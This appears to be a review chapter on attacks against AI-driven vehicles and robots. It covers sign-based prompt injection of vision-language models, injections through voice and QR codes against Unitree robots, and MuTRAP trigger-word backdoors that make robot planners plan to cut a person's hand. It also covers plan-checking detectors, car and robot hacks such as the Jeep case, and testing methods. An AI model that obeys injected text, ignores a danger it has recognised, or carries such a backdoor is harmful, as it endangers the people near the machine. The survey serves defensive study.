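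An arbitrary sign with an order on it often fails. DriveLM ignored a sign telling it to go ahead, but followed the same words in different colours. The researchers therefore automated the search for signs that work. A second language model proposed short phrases, then used the results to propose better ones. An optimiser then tried combinations of phrase and colour, keeping those that worked across many images.

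The wording mattered more than the colours. On the landing task with OpenAI's GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for badly chosen words in optimised colours. When both wording and colours were optimised, the success rate was 72.75%.

The team also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car in a hallway. Another robot blocked the car's path, so the correct command was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model told the car to proceed. The table shows the percentage of cases where each model produced the attacker's chosen output, with and without a sign. The first three rows use images the team did not use to design the signs.

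| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone identifies a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car chooses an action | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The no-sign columns show that InternVL2.5, a small open model, chose the attacker's action in a third of the driving scenes even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o performed these tasks better but was also easier to hijack. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading of text, and if they are right, more capable models won't be safer by default.

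In one robot-car test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision if it moved forward, but it proceeded anyway. Its explanation was that the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Because the model had identified the danger correctly, a test of its perception alone would not have revealed the failure.

Most of these figures measure a model's answers to still images. The robot-car rates also come from photographs, and they count commands rather than collisions. The best evidence from a whole system is a flight simulation in which the drone acted on the model's choice. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign labeling it safe.

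The attacker in this study never touches the vehicle or its software, but knows the standing instructions that the developer gave the model and can try signs on the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that they tested general-purpose models as sold, without extra training for driving or against attacks. They tested no defence. Both models are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a machine that enters service today.

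UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls the work the first academic exploration of this kind of attack on embodied AI. Misleading text in images was already a known problem, and an earlier method had used physical signs. The new element was the attempt to control a machine's next action with a sign that still works when the camera view changes.

### Whether commercial cars are affected

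The study included no commercial vehicles, so it doesn't show that one would follow such a sign. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, that the attack would matter only to a car that relied entirely on a single vision-language-action model. An unnamed source at a self-driving firm said that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model.

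Both answers date from February 2026 and come from people with a stake in the matter, but they are consistent with Waymo's published design, which includes a separate check on the trajectory. Such a car may still contain a vision-language model that a sign can mislead. The risk depends on how much that model's output can affect what the car does.

Mobileye describes a vote among camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake. That should help against a sign that directs the car into a group of pedestrians, because the radar and lidar still detect them. It should help less against a sign that sends the car the wrong way down an empty street, where they have nothing to detect. For that case, Mobileye points to its shared map, which lets the system give less weight to a new sign that other drivers haven't followed. But genuine roadworks signs are also new at first, so the car can't dismiss every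 unfamiliar sign.

### Commands to robots already on sale

The evidence for robots includes commercial products. According to heise online's *39C3*, a report from a hacker conference in December 2025, Unitree's G1 humanoid passes voice commands to a ChatGPT model, which turns them into actions. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao used prompt injection against that model and gained control of the robot's computer.

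In August 2026 a group called BT6 presented a related attack on Unitree's Go2 robot dog at Black Hat, a security conference in the United States. BT6 published its slides, and *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) summarised the work for the Russian site SecurityLab. The dog ran on two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. The attackers used only the dog's built-in camera and microphone, without stealing passwords or changing firmware.

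In one test, people spoke near the dog, and the model treated their words as part of its situation and could switch to more aggressive behaviour. In another, the dog's camera picked up a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. The article's headline says the dog attacked a person, but the text says only that its behaviour changed markedly after it scanned the code. Antipov gives no success rates and doesn't mention any customer who runs the dog on this model. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a physical robot, but not how often it works or whether robots in use are exposed to it.

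BT6 also describes how text or speech that a robot took in earlier can make it ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later commands. A human supervisor's spoken "stop" is therefore a weak safeguard if it passes through the same model that the attacker has influenced.

Researchers have also repeatedly talked language-model robots out of their safety rules through conversation alone.

### How a backdoor gets into a planner

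Prompt injection needs the attacker's words to outweigh the model's training, whereas a backdoor is part of that training.

Robot makers typically rent a general language model on a central server and adapt it to the job, rather than training one from scratch. They might adapt it with a soft prompt, a small block of learned numbers that the robot sends with each request. Whoever supplies the examples for that adaptation, or runs it, could plant a backdoor without access to the robot or the central model, so a maker who audits only those two would find nothing.

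Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, express the attacker's goal as a sum of two errors to minimise:

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(F(P\oplus x),\,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(F(P\oplus x\oplus\tau),\,y_t)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the unchanged central model, $P$ is the soft prompt, and $x$ is a request such as "make coffee". The symbol $\oplus$ joins pieces of input, and $\ell$ measures how far the generated plan is from the desired one. The first term rewards the correct plan $y$ for a normal request. The second rewards the attacker's plan $y_t$ when the request also contains the trigger $\tau$.

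The attacker uses the first term to train the robot to handle ordinary requests well, so testers who give it ordinary requests miss the backdoor. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the robot without revealing the backdoor.

A trigger can be a word or something the camera sees. The Robot Report traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 experiment in which a small pattern on a stop sign made a classifier label it a speed-limit sign. By 2025, researchers had developed BadVLA, a backdoor that changes a robot's movements directly. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked real robot arms in *TrojanRobot*. In one of their examples, an instruction to move a board to a person became an instruction to move the person to the board.

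### The apple and the artificial hand

A team at Binghamton University in New York built MuTRAP, a backdoor for robot planners. The team first described it in 2025 and had presented it at a robotics conference by October 2026. It uses several trigger words, so the attacker can switch to another if someone discovers one.

Al Nahian and colleagues planted the backdoor in planners based on seven open language models, using household tasks. The malicious plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. When the request contained a trigger, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the malicious steps. This measure counts each step separately, including harmless ones such as finding a knife, but even if every missing step had been the cut, at least 92% of the plans would still have included it. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the output was free of harmful steps by the team's measure.

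The team also ran the planners' normal plans in a household simulator. Poisoned planners completed slightly more tasks on average than clean ones, but success rates on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. One model's success rate at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, while another's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A maker with a clean version for comparison might notice these changes but wouldn't necessarily suspect an attack.

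A backdoor is easier to detect when its trigger words are poorly chosen. When the team chose ten trigger words by hand, other words in the same position set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. Choosing the triggers by optimisation cut that to 2.5%. At that rate, a tester who added odd words to 200 requests could still expect about five malicious plans. The 2.5% figure comes from one small, old model, so such a test is worth trying but may not work.

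For the physical demonstration, the team used a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and an artificial hand on the table. Someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word. The planner had the robot put the apple on the cutting board, pick up the knife, and then aim the cut at the hand. The demonstration shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but it doesn't give a success rate for real hardware.

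The attacker has to get the trigger into the request as well as into the training data, and anyone who can do that might be able to order the harmful act directly. The backdoor therefore adds most when the robot would refuse an open order to hurt someone, or when an innocent user can be led to say the trigger word. Al Nahian and colleagues tested neither case. They also had no access to proprietary models and no suitable data from factories or hospitals.

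### Checking the plan before the robot moves

The same group proposed a detector, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which a second language model judges the finished plan. Each step of a harmful plan can look innocent on its own, as when a robot pours bleach into a cup and later serves coffee in it. To catch such plans, PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then goes through the plan action by action and records what each one has changed. If the judge flags an action, the robot stops.

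To test it, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour from a set of 91 examples, sometimes spreading the steps widely. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge catches, and precision is the share of flagged plans that really are harmful. These are the results, in percent, for the three judges that did best with a single reading:

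| Judge | Single reading: precision | Single reading: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 94.6 |

With these judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as a single reading but raised many more false alarms, because a judge that considers one action at a time may flag walking towards a rubbish bin as suspicious. PROTEA did help three weaker judges, which had caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans in a single reading. A maker who can use a strong judge should probably choose the simpler single reading.

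False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in the test. If half the test plans were harmful, a single reading by Grok-3-mini flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. In a home where one plan in 10,000 is malicious, that rate would produce more than 700 false alarms for each attack, and most owners would switch the detector off long before the attack came.

The two Binghamton results also don't show that PROTEA would catch a MuTRAP attack, because Altaweel and colleagues tested it on their own set of harmful plans, not on the output of a planner with a MuTRAP backdoor. Their six categories of harm include fire, poisoning and injury to animals, but not cutting a person. A judge would probably flag a plan that openly lists cutting a hand, but an attacker who knew about the judge would choose a less obvious plan. Nobody has measured how PROTEA performs against an attacker who adapts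 to it.

PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy, so a maker who obtained both the judge and the planner's training from the same compromised supplier would gain little from it. The method also needs a written plan to check. A vision-language-action model may not produce one, in which case the remaining defense is independent limits on the machine's movement.

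## Attacks through software and networks

An intruder who controls the computer that sends a machine its movement commands can change what the machine does without using a misleading sign or a poisoned model. The cameras, perception software and planner can all work correctly while the machine departs from the plan.

### Commands that bypass the model

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, each running one function, such as the brakes or the steering. They exchange short messages over an internal network, usually a CAN bus. A standard CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so the brake computer acts on any correctly formed message, whether it came from the driving software or from a hijacked radio. Waymo's validation layer blocks bad trajectories, but such a layer can't block a command that enters the network after it.

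An intruder can also attack through systems outside the vehicle. Someone who controls the update channel can switch off a safety check or replace the driving model. Another route is the remote assistance link, which company staff use to help a stuck car. If the link lets staff steer the car directly, an intruder who gains access to it can do the same. If staff can only suggest a path, which the car checks against its own sensors, the intruder can still strand the car or send it the wrong way.

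In 2018, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, security researchers who hacked cars before joining the robotaxi company Cruise, named both links as possible targets. According to Dark Reading's *Miller & Valasek*, they also listed the service that manages the fleet. They worried most about a remote attacker gaining physical control of the vehicle.

### What changes without a driver

When Miller and Valasek turned a Jeep's steering wheel by computer command, the driver had a chance to resist. Miller points out that passengers in a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal won't have that chance. A robot's operator can also lose control. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes flaws in the control app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and another let an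 attacker on the local network stop the real operator from taking back control. Spain's cybersecurity agency, which published the flaws, knew of no fix.

Because the cars in a driverless fleet share software, a flaw in one car is probably present in all of them. The cars are also constantly connected to the company's servers, so an attacker can look for flaws through that connection at any time.

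These features help the defender too. Miller and Valasek note that a company-owned fleet returns to a garage each day, where technicians can inspect the cars and update their software, while an ordinary car rarely gets an update. The company can also shut down a faulty car remotely. But an intruder in the fleet's control system could send the same shutdown command to every car at once, including those in traffic.

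### The Jeep Cherokee

The founding case involved a car with no self-driving software. In July 2015, Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee on a highway while Miller and Valasek sent commands to it from miles away. The accelerator stopped working, and the car slowed from 70 mph (113 km/h) to a crawl. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) showed that an attacker did not need close physical access to a car. Critics had objected that such access was necessary after researchers began sending false messages inside cars in 2010.

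They entered through the entertainment unit, which had a mobile connection, and from there reached the network that carries driving commands. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint notice with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists what they could do: at 5 to 10 mph, shut down the engine, disable the brakes and steer the car; at any speed, work the door locks and turn signals. The list doesn't mention the loss of acceleration that Greenberg experienced. In 2016 the pair also steered a Jeep at higher speed, though with a laptop plugged into the car.

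According to Fortune (2015), the two researchers first estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles were exposed. The recall covered about 1.4 million. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) wrote that from his living room he could have compromised any one of those vehicles, anywhere in the United States, if it was switched on.

The manufacturer had known about the weakness for 18 months. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, stated in a chronology for the regulator that an outside tester found it in January 2014. New cars began to get a fix that July, but owners of older ones had to wait until July 2015. Even then, the company planned only a free update and a letter to customers. NHTSA asked for a recall on the day Wired published its article. FCA US agreed two days later, while maintaining that the vulnerability did not legally count as a defect.

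NHTSA called the risk unreasonable because the flaw gave access to critical controls, a huge number of vehicles had it, and the researchers were about to publish most of their method. The last reason is unusual for a safety recall. Publicity doesn't make a mechanical defect like a worn brake part fail more often, but it may help others exploit a software flaw.

The mobile carrier closed the long-range route nationwide in a day, with no action by owners. The remaining short-range weaknesses needed new software in each car, which took much longer. By the first count in October 2015, the company had dealt with 537,305 vehicles, or 38%. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the figure at 98.6% by July 2017, nearly two years after the recall.

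NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the investigation, found no confirmed case of hacking outside research. NHTSA examined 30 reports, of which 26 had arrived after the Wired article, and most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning. The finding is weak evidence that no attacks occurred if cars don't record intrusions, and Miller says the attack left almost no forensic evidence. He and Valasek attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times, and it never sent the manufacturer a warning.

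### The Unitree G1

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the EDU version of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. Both gave an attacker full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. Until that summer, anyone within Bluetooth range who had a free Unitree account could exploit one of them. The other required access to the robot's own network.

Laflamme, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), says such an attacker could spy through the cameras and microphones, tamper with the robot's models and movement software, and disable collision detection and other safety checks. The robot weighs about 41 kg, so it could badly hurt a child it ran into. Laflamme proved that he could take control of the robot, but the risk of injury is his judgement.

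A compromised G1 could also attack another G1 within range. Laflamme tried this with two robots in one room, which shows that an attack can spread but not how far it would spread in a warehouse.

Unitree closed the easiest route during the summer by making its cloud service check that an account requesting information about a robot owns that robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that the route remained open to anyone whose account was linked to the target robot, or who already had its secret key. On the day after the disclosure, nobody outside Unitree could say which firmware version fixed the flaws in the robot itself. A new version followed on 1 September and, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it. Anyone putting a G1 into service should therefore ask for a test of that version and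 proof that the robot runs it.

This was at least the third public takeover of the G1 in a year. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw from September 2025 that affected four Unitree models and could let an attack spread between robots. In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reached the G1's computer by prompt injection. Laflamme's research took about three months, but AI systems that find software flaws may shorten such work.

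Other manufacturers have similar problems. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could use 167 over a network without logging in or waiting for a user to act. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127, and judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. The database covers only flaws that somebody looked for and published, so a buyer can't use these figures to judge how secure a typical robot is.

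### From one machine to a fleet

Robots that infect their neighbours have to be near each other, but an attack through a shared server doesn't have that limit. In the same December summary, Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a researcher who found that a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He took control only of a second vacuum that he owned. But in 24 hours he counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Shark's maker fixed the fault on its servers in July 2026. A vacuum cleaner can't do much harm by moving, but a larger machine could have the same fault.

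No attackers are publicly known to have stopped a whole robotaxi fleet, but accidental failures give some idea of the result. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan instead of pulling over. Some stood in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides. Police attributed the outage to a system failure (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports collisions but no injuries, and attributes the failure to the industry's dependence on central cloud systems. If a safety plan relies on each car reaching a safe fallback state, the cars must be able to do this even when the server fails.

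Three months earlier, a power cut had switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles.

### Why harm grows faster than the number of machines

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models what happens when hackers disable many cars at once. The model builds on the observation that drivers can go around one stalled car on a two-lane road, but a second car stalled beside it blocks the road.

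Suppose that stalled cars lie at random along a road of length $L$. Two of them in neighbouring lanes leave no room to weave between them if their centres are less than $s = 14$ metres apart, or twice the space a car occupies in dense traffic. The chance that a particular pair is that close is

$$q=\frac{s}{L}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right).$$

On a one-kilometre road, $q$ is about 2.8%. But with $n$ stalled cars in each lane, a two-lane road has $n^2$ possible pairs, and any of them can close it. For a road with $\ell$ lanes, a blockage needs one car in every lane, and the chance of at least one blockage is

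$$P = 1-\left(1-q^{\,\ell-1}\right)^{n^{\ell}}.$$

For one kilometre of road, the formula gives these results:

| Stalled cars in each lane | Two-lane road blocked | Three-lane road blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 74% |

On the three-lane road, doubling the number from six to twelve makes a blockage almost five times as likely. The growth slows only when a blockage is nearly certain. The formula closely matched both simulated traffic and recorded positions of real cars on American roads.

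Vivek and colleagues then applied the model to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and at 20 almost every road was blocked. Thirteen per kilometre is about a tenth of the number that would fit bumper to bumper, or roughly 30% of the cars in moderate traffic. Each of the four largest car brands accounts for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, if an attacker disabled one brand at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be above 40%, and with two brands it would be above 95%.

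Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 10% of all cars at rush hour would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly, and that stalling 20% would stop traffic completely. The victims would then include people who were never near a hacked car but needed help with a heart attack or house fire. An assessor who multiplies the harm from one stalled car by the size of the fleet would leave these people out.

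Some of the model's assumptions overstate the disruption that a given number of disabled cars would cause, and others understate it. The model keeps disabled cars where they stop, whereas real ones might reach the roadside, and police could push or tow them. It also treats a single-lane street as closed once one car stalls there, although some drivers would mount the pavement to get past. On the other hand, the city-wide calculation leaves out queues that spill into other streets, and an attacker who picks the worst junctions would need fewer cars than one who stops them at random. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, expects that including more of these effects would lower the number of cars needed. The study doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is or count the crashes that might happen as the cars stop.

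A robotaxi fleet of today's size is probably too small to cut a city into disconnected parts. When 2,500 disabled cars were spread over Manhattan in simulation, more than 95% of street segments stayed open, but in one random run the cars closed over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. In San Francisco, fewer than half as many cars obstructed emergency vehicles, although failed traffic lights had already slowed the city. Keeping a fleet too small to cause citywide gridlock is therefore not enough to make it safe. The number of cars an attacker can reach in one intrusion matters more, and a company can reduce that number by splitting the fleet's network.

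### Suppliers with remote access

A supplier already has permission to send updates, so it doesn't have to break in. A government or a criminal with power over the supplier could use the same access.

The US rule on connected vehicles treats such access as a risk in itself. As issued in January 2025, it covers certain Chinese and Russian technology that links a car to outside networks, and the software that drives an automated one. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The rule covers passenger cars but not heavy vehicles such as buses. Antipov (2026), in *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности*, also reports a US ban on the sale of Chinese humanoid robots, over fears that include hijacking and falsified updates.

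In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates. Yutong could reach its bus through a Romanian SIM card, and Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that this connection extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. According to Fortune (2025), Ruter said Yutong couldn't drive the bus remotely. Ruter had more than 100 Yutong buses.

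Yutong called remote control technically impossible. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company also said updates need the operator's explicit approval and don't affect the systems that control the vehicle. Yutong and Ruter agree that nobody in China can steer a bus in Oslo, but they disagree about whether Yutong could stop one. Ruter's finding deserves more weight because it examined the bus and has less to gain from the answer. But finding that Yutong has the access to stop a bus isn't evidence that it has done so or intends to.

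*Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, is tightening its security in response to the Norwegian test. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* mentions a Danish review that found no documented security gap peculiar to Chinese buses. Movia can still have reason to tighten security, because any manufacturer with a remote connection to its vehicles can misuse it or lose control of it, including American ones, as the Jeep case showed, though the supplier's nationality affects who might force it to act.

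Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that removing the SIM card doesn't solve the security problem. Removing it is even less of an option for a driverless car that depends on remote services. Unlike the makers of the Oslo buses, which have human drivers, the supplier of an AI-controlled vehicle provides the software that decides where to steer, so its updates could change how the vehicle moves as well as whether it runs.

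Miller's main lesson from the Jeep was that a vehicle should check a digital signature before it accepts new software. This check stops outsiders but not the supplier, which holds the signing key. Ruter's answer is to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. A robotaxi operator could try the same, but a delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, and the operator would struggle to tell whether a new driving model contains a backdoor.

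## Testing whether an attack endangers people

An intruder who controls a car's brakes can clearly hurt someone, but it takes a test to find out whether a sticker on a road sign can, because the car may recognise the sign a moment later or stop for another reason. An attack succeeds at the model level if it causes a wrong output. This is easy to measure, but a decision about deployment depends on system-level success. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the machine's functional or safety requirements. Such a failure doesn't always injure someone. For example, a car that stops half a metre past the line at an empty junction has failed by this definition.

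### From one model to the finished product

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, starting with tests of the model alone. Testers feed it images altered by the attack, or film a printed pattern from several distances, and count the frames in which the output is wrong. They need little more than a computer, a printer and a camera, so they can try many patterns and keep the promising ones. But these tests don't include steering or braking, so they can't show what the car would do.

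The next step is to run the whole machine in a simulator. In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded images, and its decisions have no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, each steering command changes the next image, so errors can grow or correct themselves. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen and colleagues (2022) simulated stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results for the detection model alone often contradicted what the car did. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in words. When a model was already failing without an attack, the attack sometimes replaced one kind of incident with another, so the count for one kind could even fall.

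Simulation takes engineering time, but testers can crash the car as often as they like. However, they can also give the attacker abilities that nobody has on a real street. In *Off the Rails* (2026), driving models had a collision rate of 38.4% when the attacker could alter the pixels of each frame separately, and 13.6% when the attacker used one fixed patch, which is closer to something an attacker could print. Platforms such as *MetAdv* (2025) bring simulated tests closer to real conditions by connecting the simulator to a physical vehicle.

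Testing on a closed track adds real light, sensors and brakes. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers placed mirrors of three sizes, at three angles, in front of a vehicle's lidar and let its full driving software take control. Track tests tend to be few and slow because they require extra people and permission. The tests in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) needed special permission to use closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the car, another watched for pedestrians with a remote emergency brake in hand, and a third handled the attack. Track tests can prove that an attack is physically possible, but they can't show how often it would work in ordinary traffic. Cost and safety probably also explain a split that *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) found in a survey, where 62.3% of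 academic researchers used simulation, while 52.7% of industry practitioners focused on real-world tests.

Finally, testers can try the attack on the product as sold. Its models may differ from anything in a laboratory, and it may have safeguards that no research system has. Testers must buy, borrow or hire the product, and they usually can't look inside it, so they may see that an attack failed without learning why.

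### Stickers on signs and four commercial cars

The first large test of this last kind was *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The team tested whether published attacks on sign recognition work on cars that people can buy.

The team chose three methods for hiding a sign from a camera, all of which had already fooled models other than the ones they were designed on. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. They used each method to optimise patterns on each of two openly available detection models, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The four cars came from four of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. That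 made five recognition functions to attack with six patterns each, or 30 combinations.

The tests took place in sunshine on the empty roof of a car park, at the site's limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). The car drove past the sign three times for each combination, and the attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver would need it. The tests took more than two hours per car.

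The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for models the attacker hadn't seen. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, but no pattern hid the speed limit from it. The original figures were also a poor guide to which method would work. One of the successful patterns came from a method with a reported rate of 18.9%. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had used it to fool a commercial car.

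The average of 6.67% understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable car, since anyone with the right sticker might keep it from detecting a stop sign. A reviewer should look at the worst result for each function of the product under review.

The study measured what the dashboard showed, not whether the car braked. The cars also had human drivers, who could still see the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

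### How a car's memory changes the odds

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each of the four cars in front of an ordinary sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory when they drove on, and cleared it only after passing the spot where it had stood. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds.

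To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To invent a sign, it needs to succeed only once. Suppose that the car has 20 independent chances to recognise a sign, and that the attack fools the model with probability 0.9 each time:

$$P(\text{hide}) = 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12, \qquad P(\text{invent}) = 1-(1-0.9)^{20} \approx 1.$$

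The attack fools the model 90% of the time but hides a real sign on only about one approach in eight, while the model is almost certain to detect a sign that the attack invents. Even a pattern that works only 10% of the time would make the model detect a nonexistent sign on 88% of approaches.

In practice the chances aren't independent, because a pattern that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. If each pattern either worked for a whole approach or not at all, hiding and inventing would both succeed 90% of the time. The true success rate for hiding should lie between 12% and 90%.

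The paper's own metrics also multiply probabilities, but they let the attack's strength vary with distance and work out the number of chances from the car's speed:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

SysHA estimates how often an attack hides a sign from the whole system, and SysAA estimates how often it makes the system register a sign that isn't there. The distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, $d$, is divided into $n$ stretches. In stretch $i$, the attack hides the sign in a share $f_i$ of frames, or makes a false one appear in a share $g_i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The team didn't know $t$ exactly, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

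One attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames but had a system-level success rate of only 6.6%, even when the attacker knew the model. Another hid it in 87.1% of frames and had a system-level rate of 45.1%. When the same method was used to make the model detect signs that weren't there, it worked in only about a third as many frames, but its system-level rate was 87.6%.

The formula also suggests that the rooftop tests gave the cars more chances to recognise the sign than normal driving would. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so at normal speed it would have about a fifth as many chances. Some patterns that failed on the roof might therefore work on a road. Memory can't fully explain the patterns' failures, because the one car without it also resisted all six. The patterns probably worked better against the public models than against the cars'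 own.

If a car's memory makes real signs harder to hide, it should also make false signs easier to introduce, and a later test on commercial products fits that prediction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes posters made with an image generator that resemble street art but register as traffic signs. On two commercial cars, the posters made the display show a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs. In simulation, a poster imitating a stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Older attacks caused none, because the car recognised their false signs only at close range, too late to react. A car that passes a test with hidden signs therefore still needs a separate test with false ones.

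### Driving with corrupted cameras

The results in simulation can be much worse. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra et al., WACV 2026) tested attacks on two research driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both models use cameras and lidar, and the attacks left the lidar untouched. One attack blurred the camera images, as sound can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint patterns meant to create ghost objects. The attacker had no access to either driving model.

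The driving score starts from $R$, the percentage of the route completed, and multiplies it by a penalty $p_j$ for each violation:

$$\text{score}=R\prod_j p_j .$$

The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. These are some of the results:

| Driving model | Attack | Route completed | Collisions | Score |
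|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Transfuser | Blur, every frame | 64.8% | 11 | 0.13 |
| Transfuser | Blur, every 4th frame | 100% | 3 | 18 |
| Transfuser | Blur, every 11th frame | 100% | 2 | 36 |
| Transfuser | Strong stripes, every frame | 0.3% | 0 | 0.26 |
| Transfuser | Strong stripes, every 4th frame | 100% | 0 | 100 |
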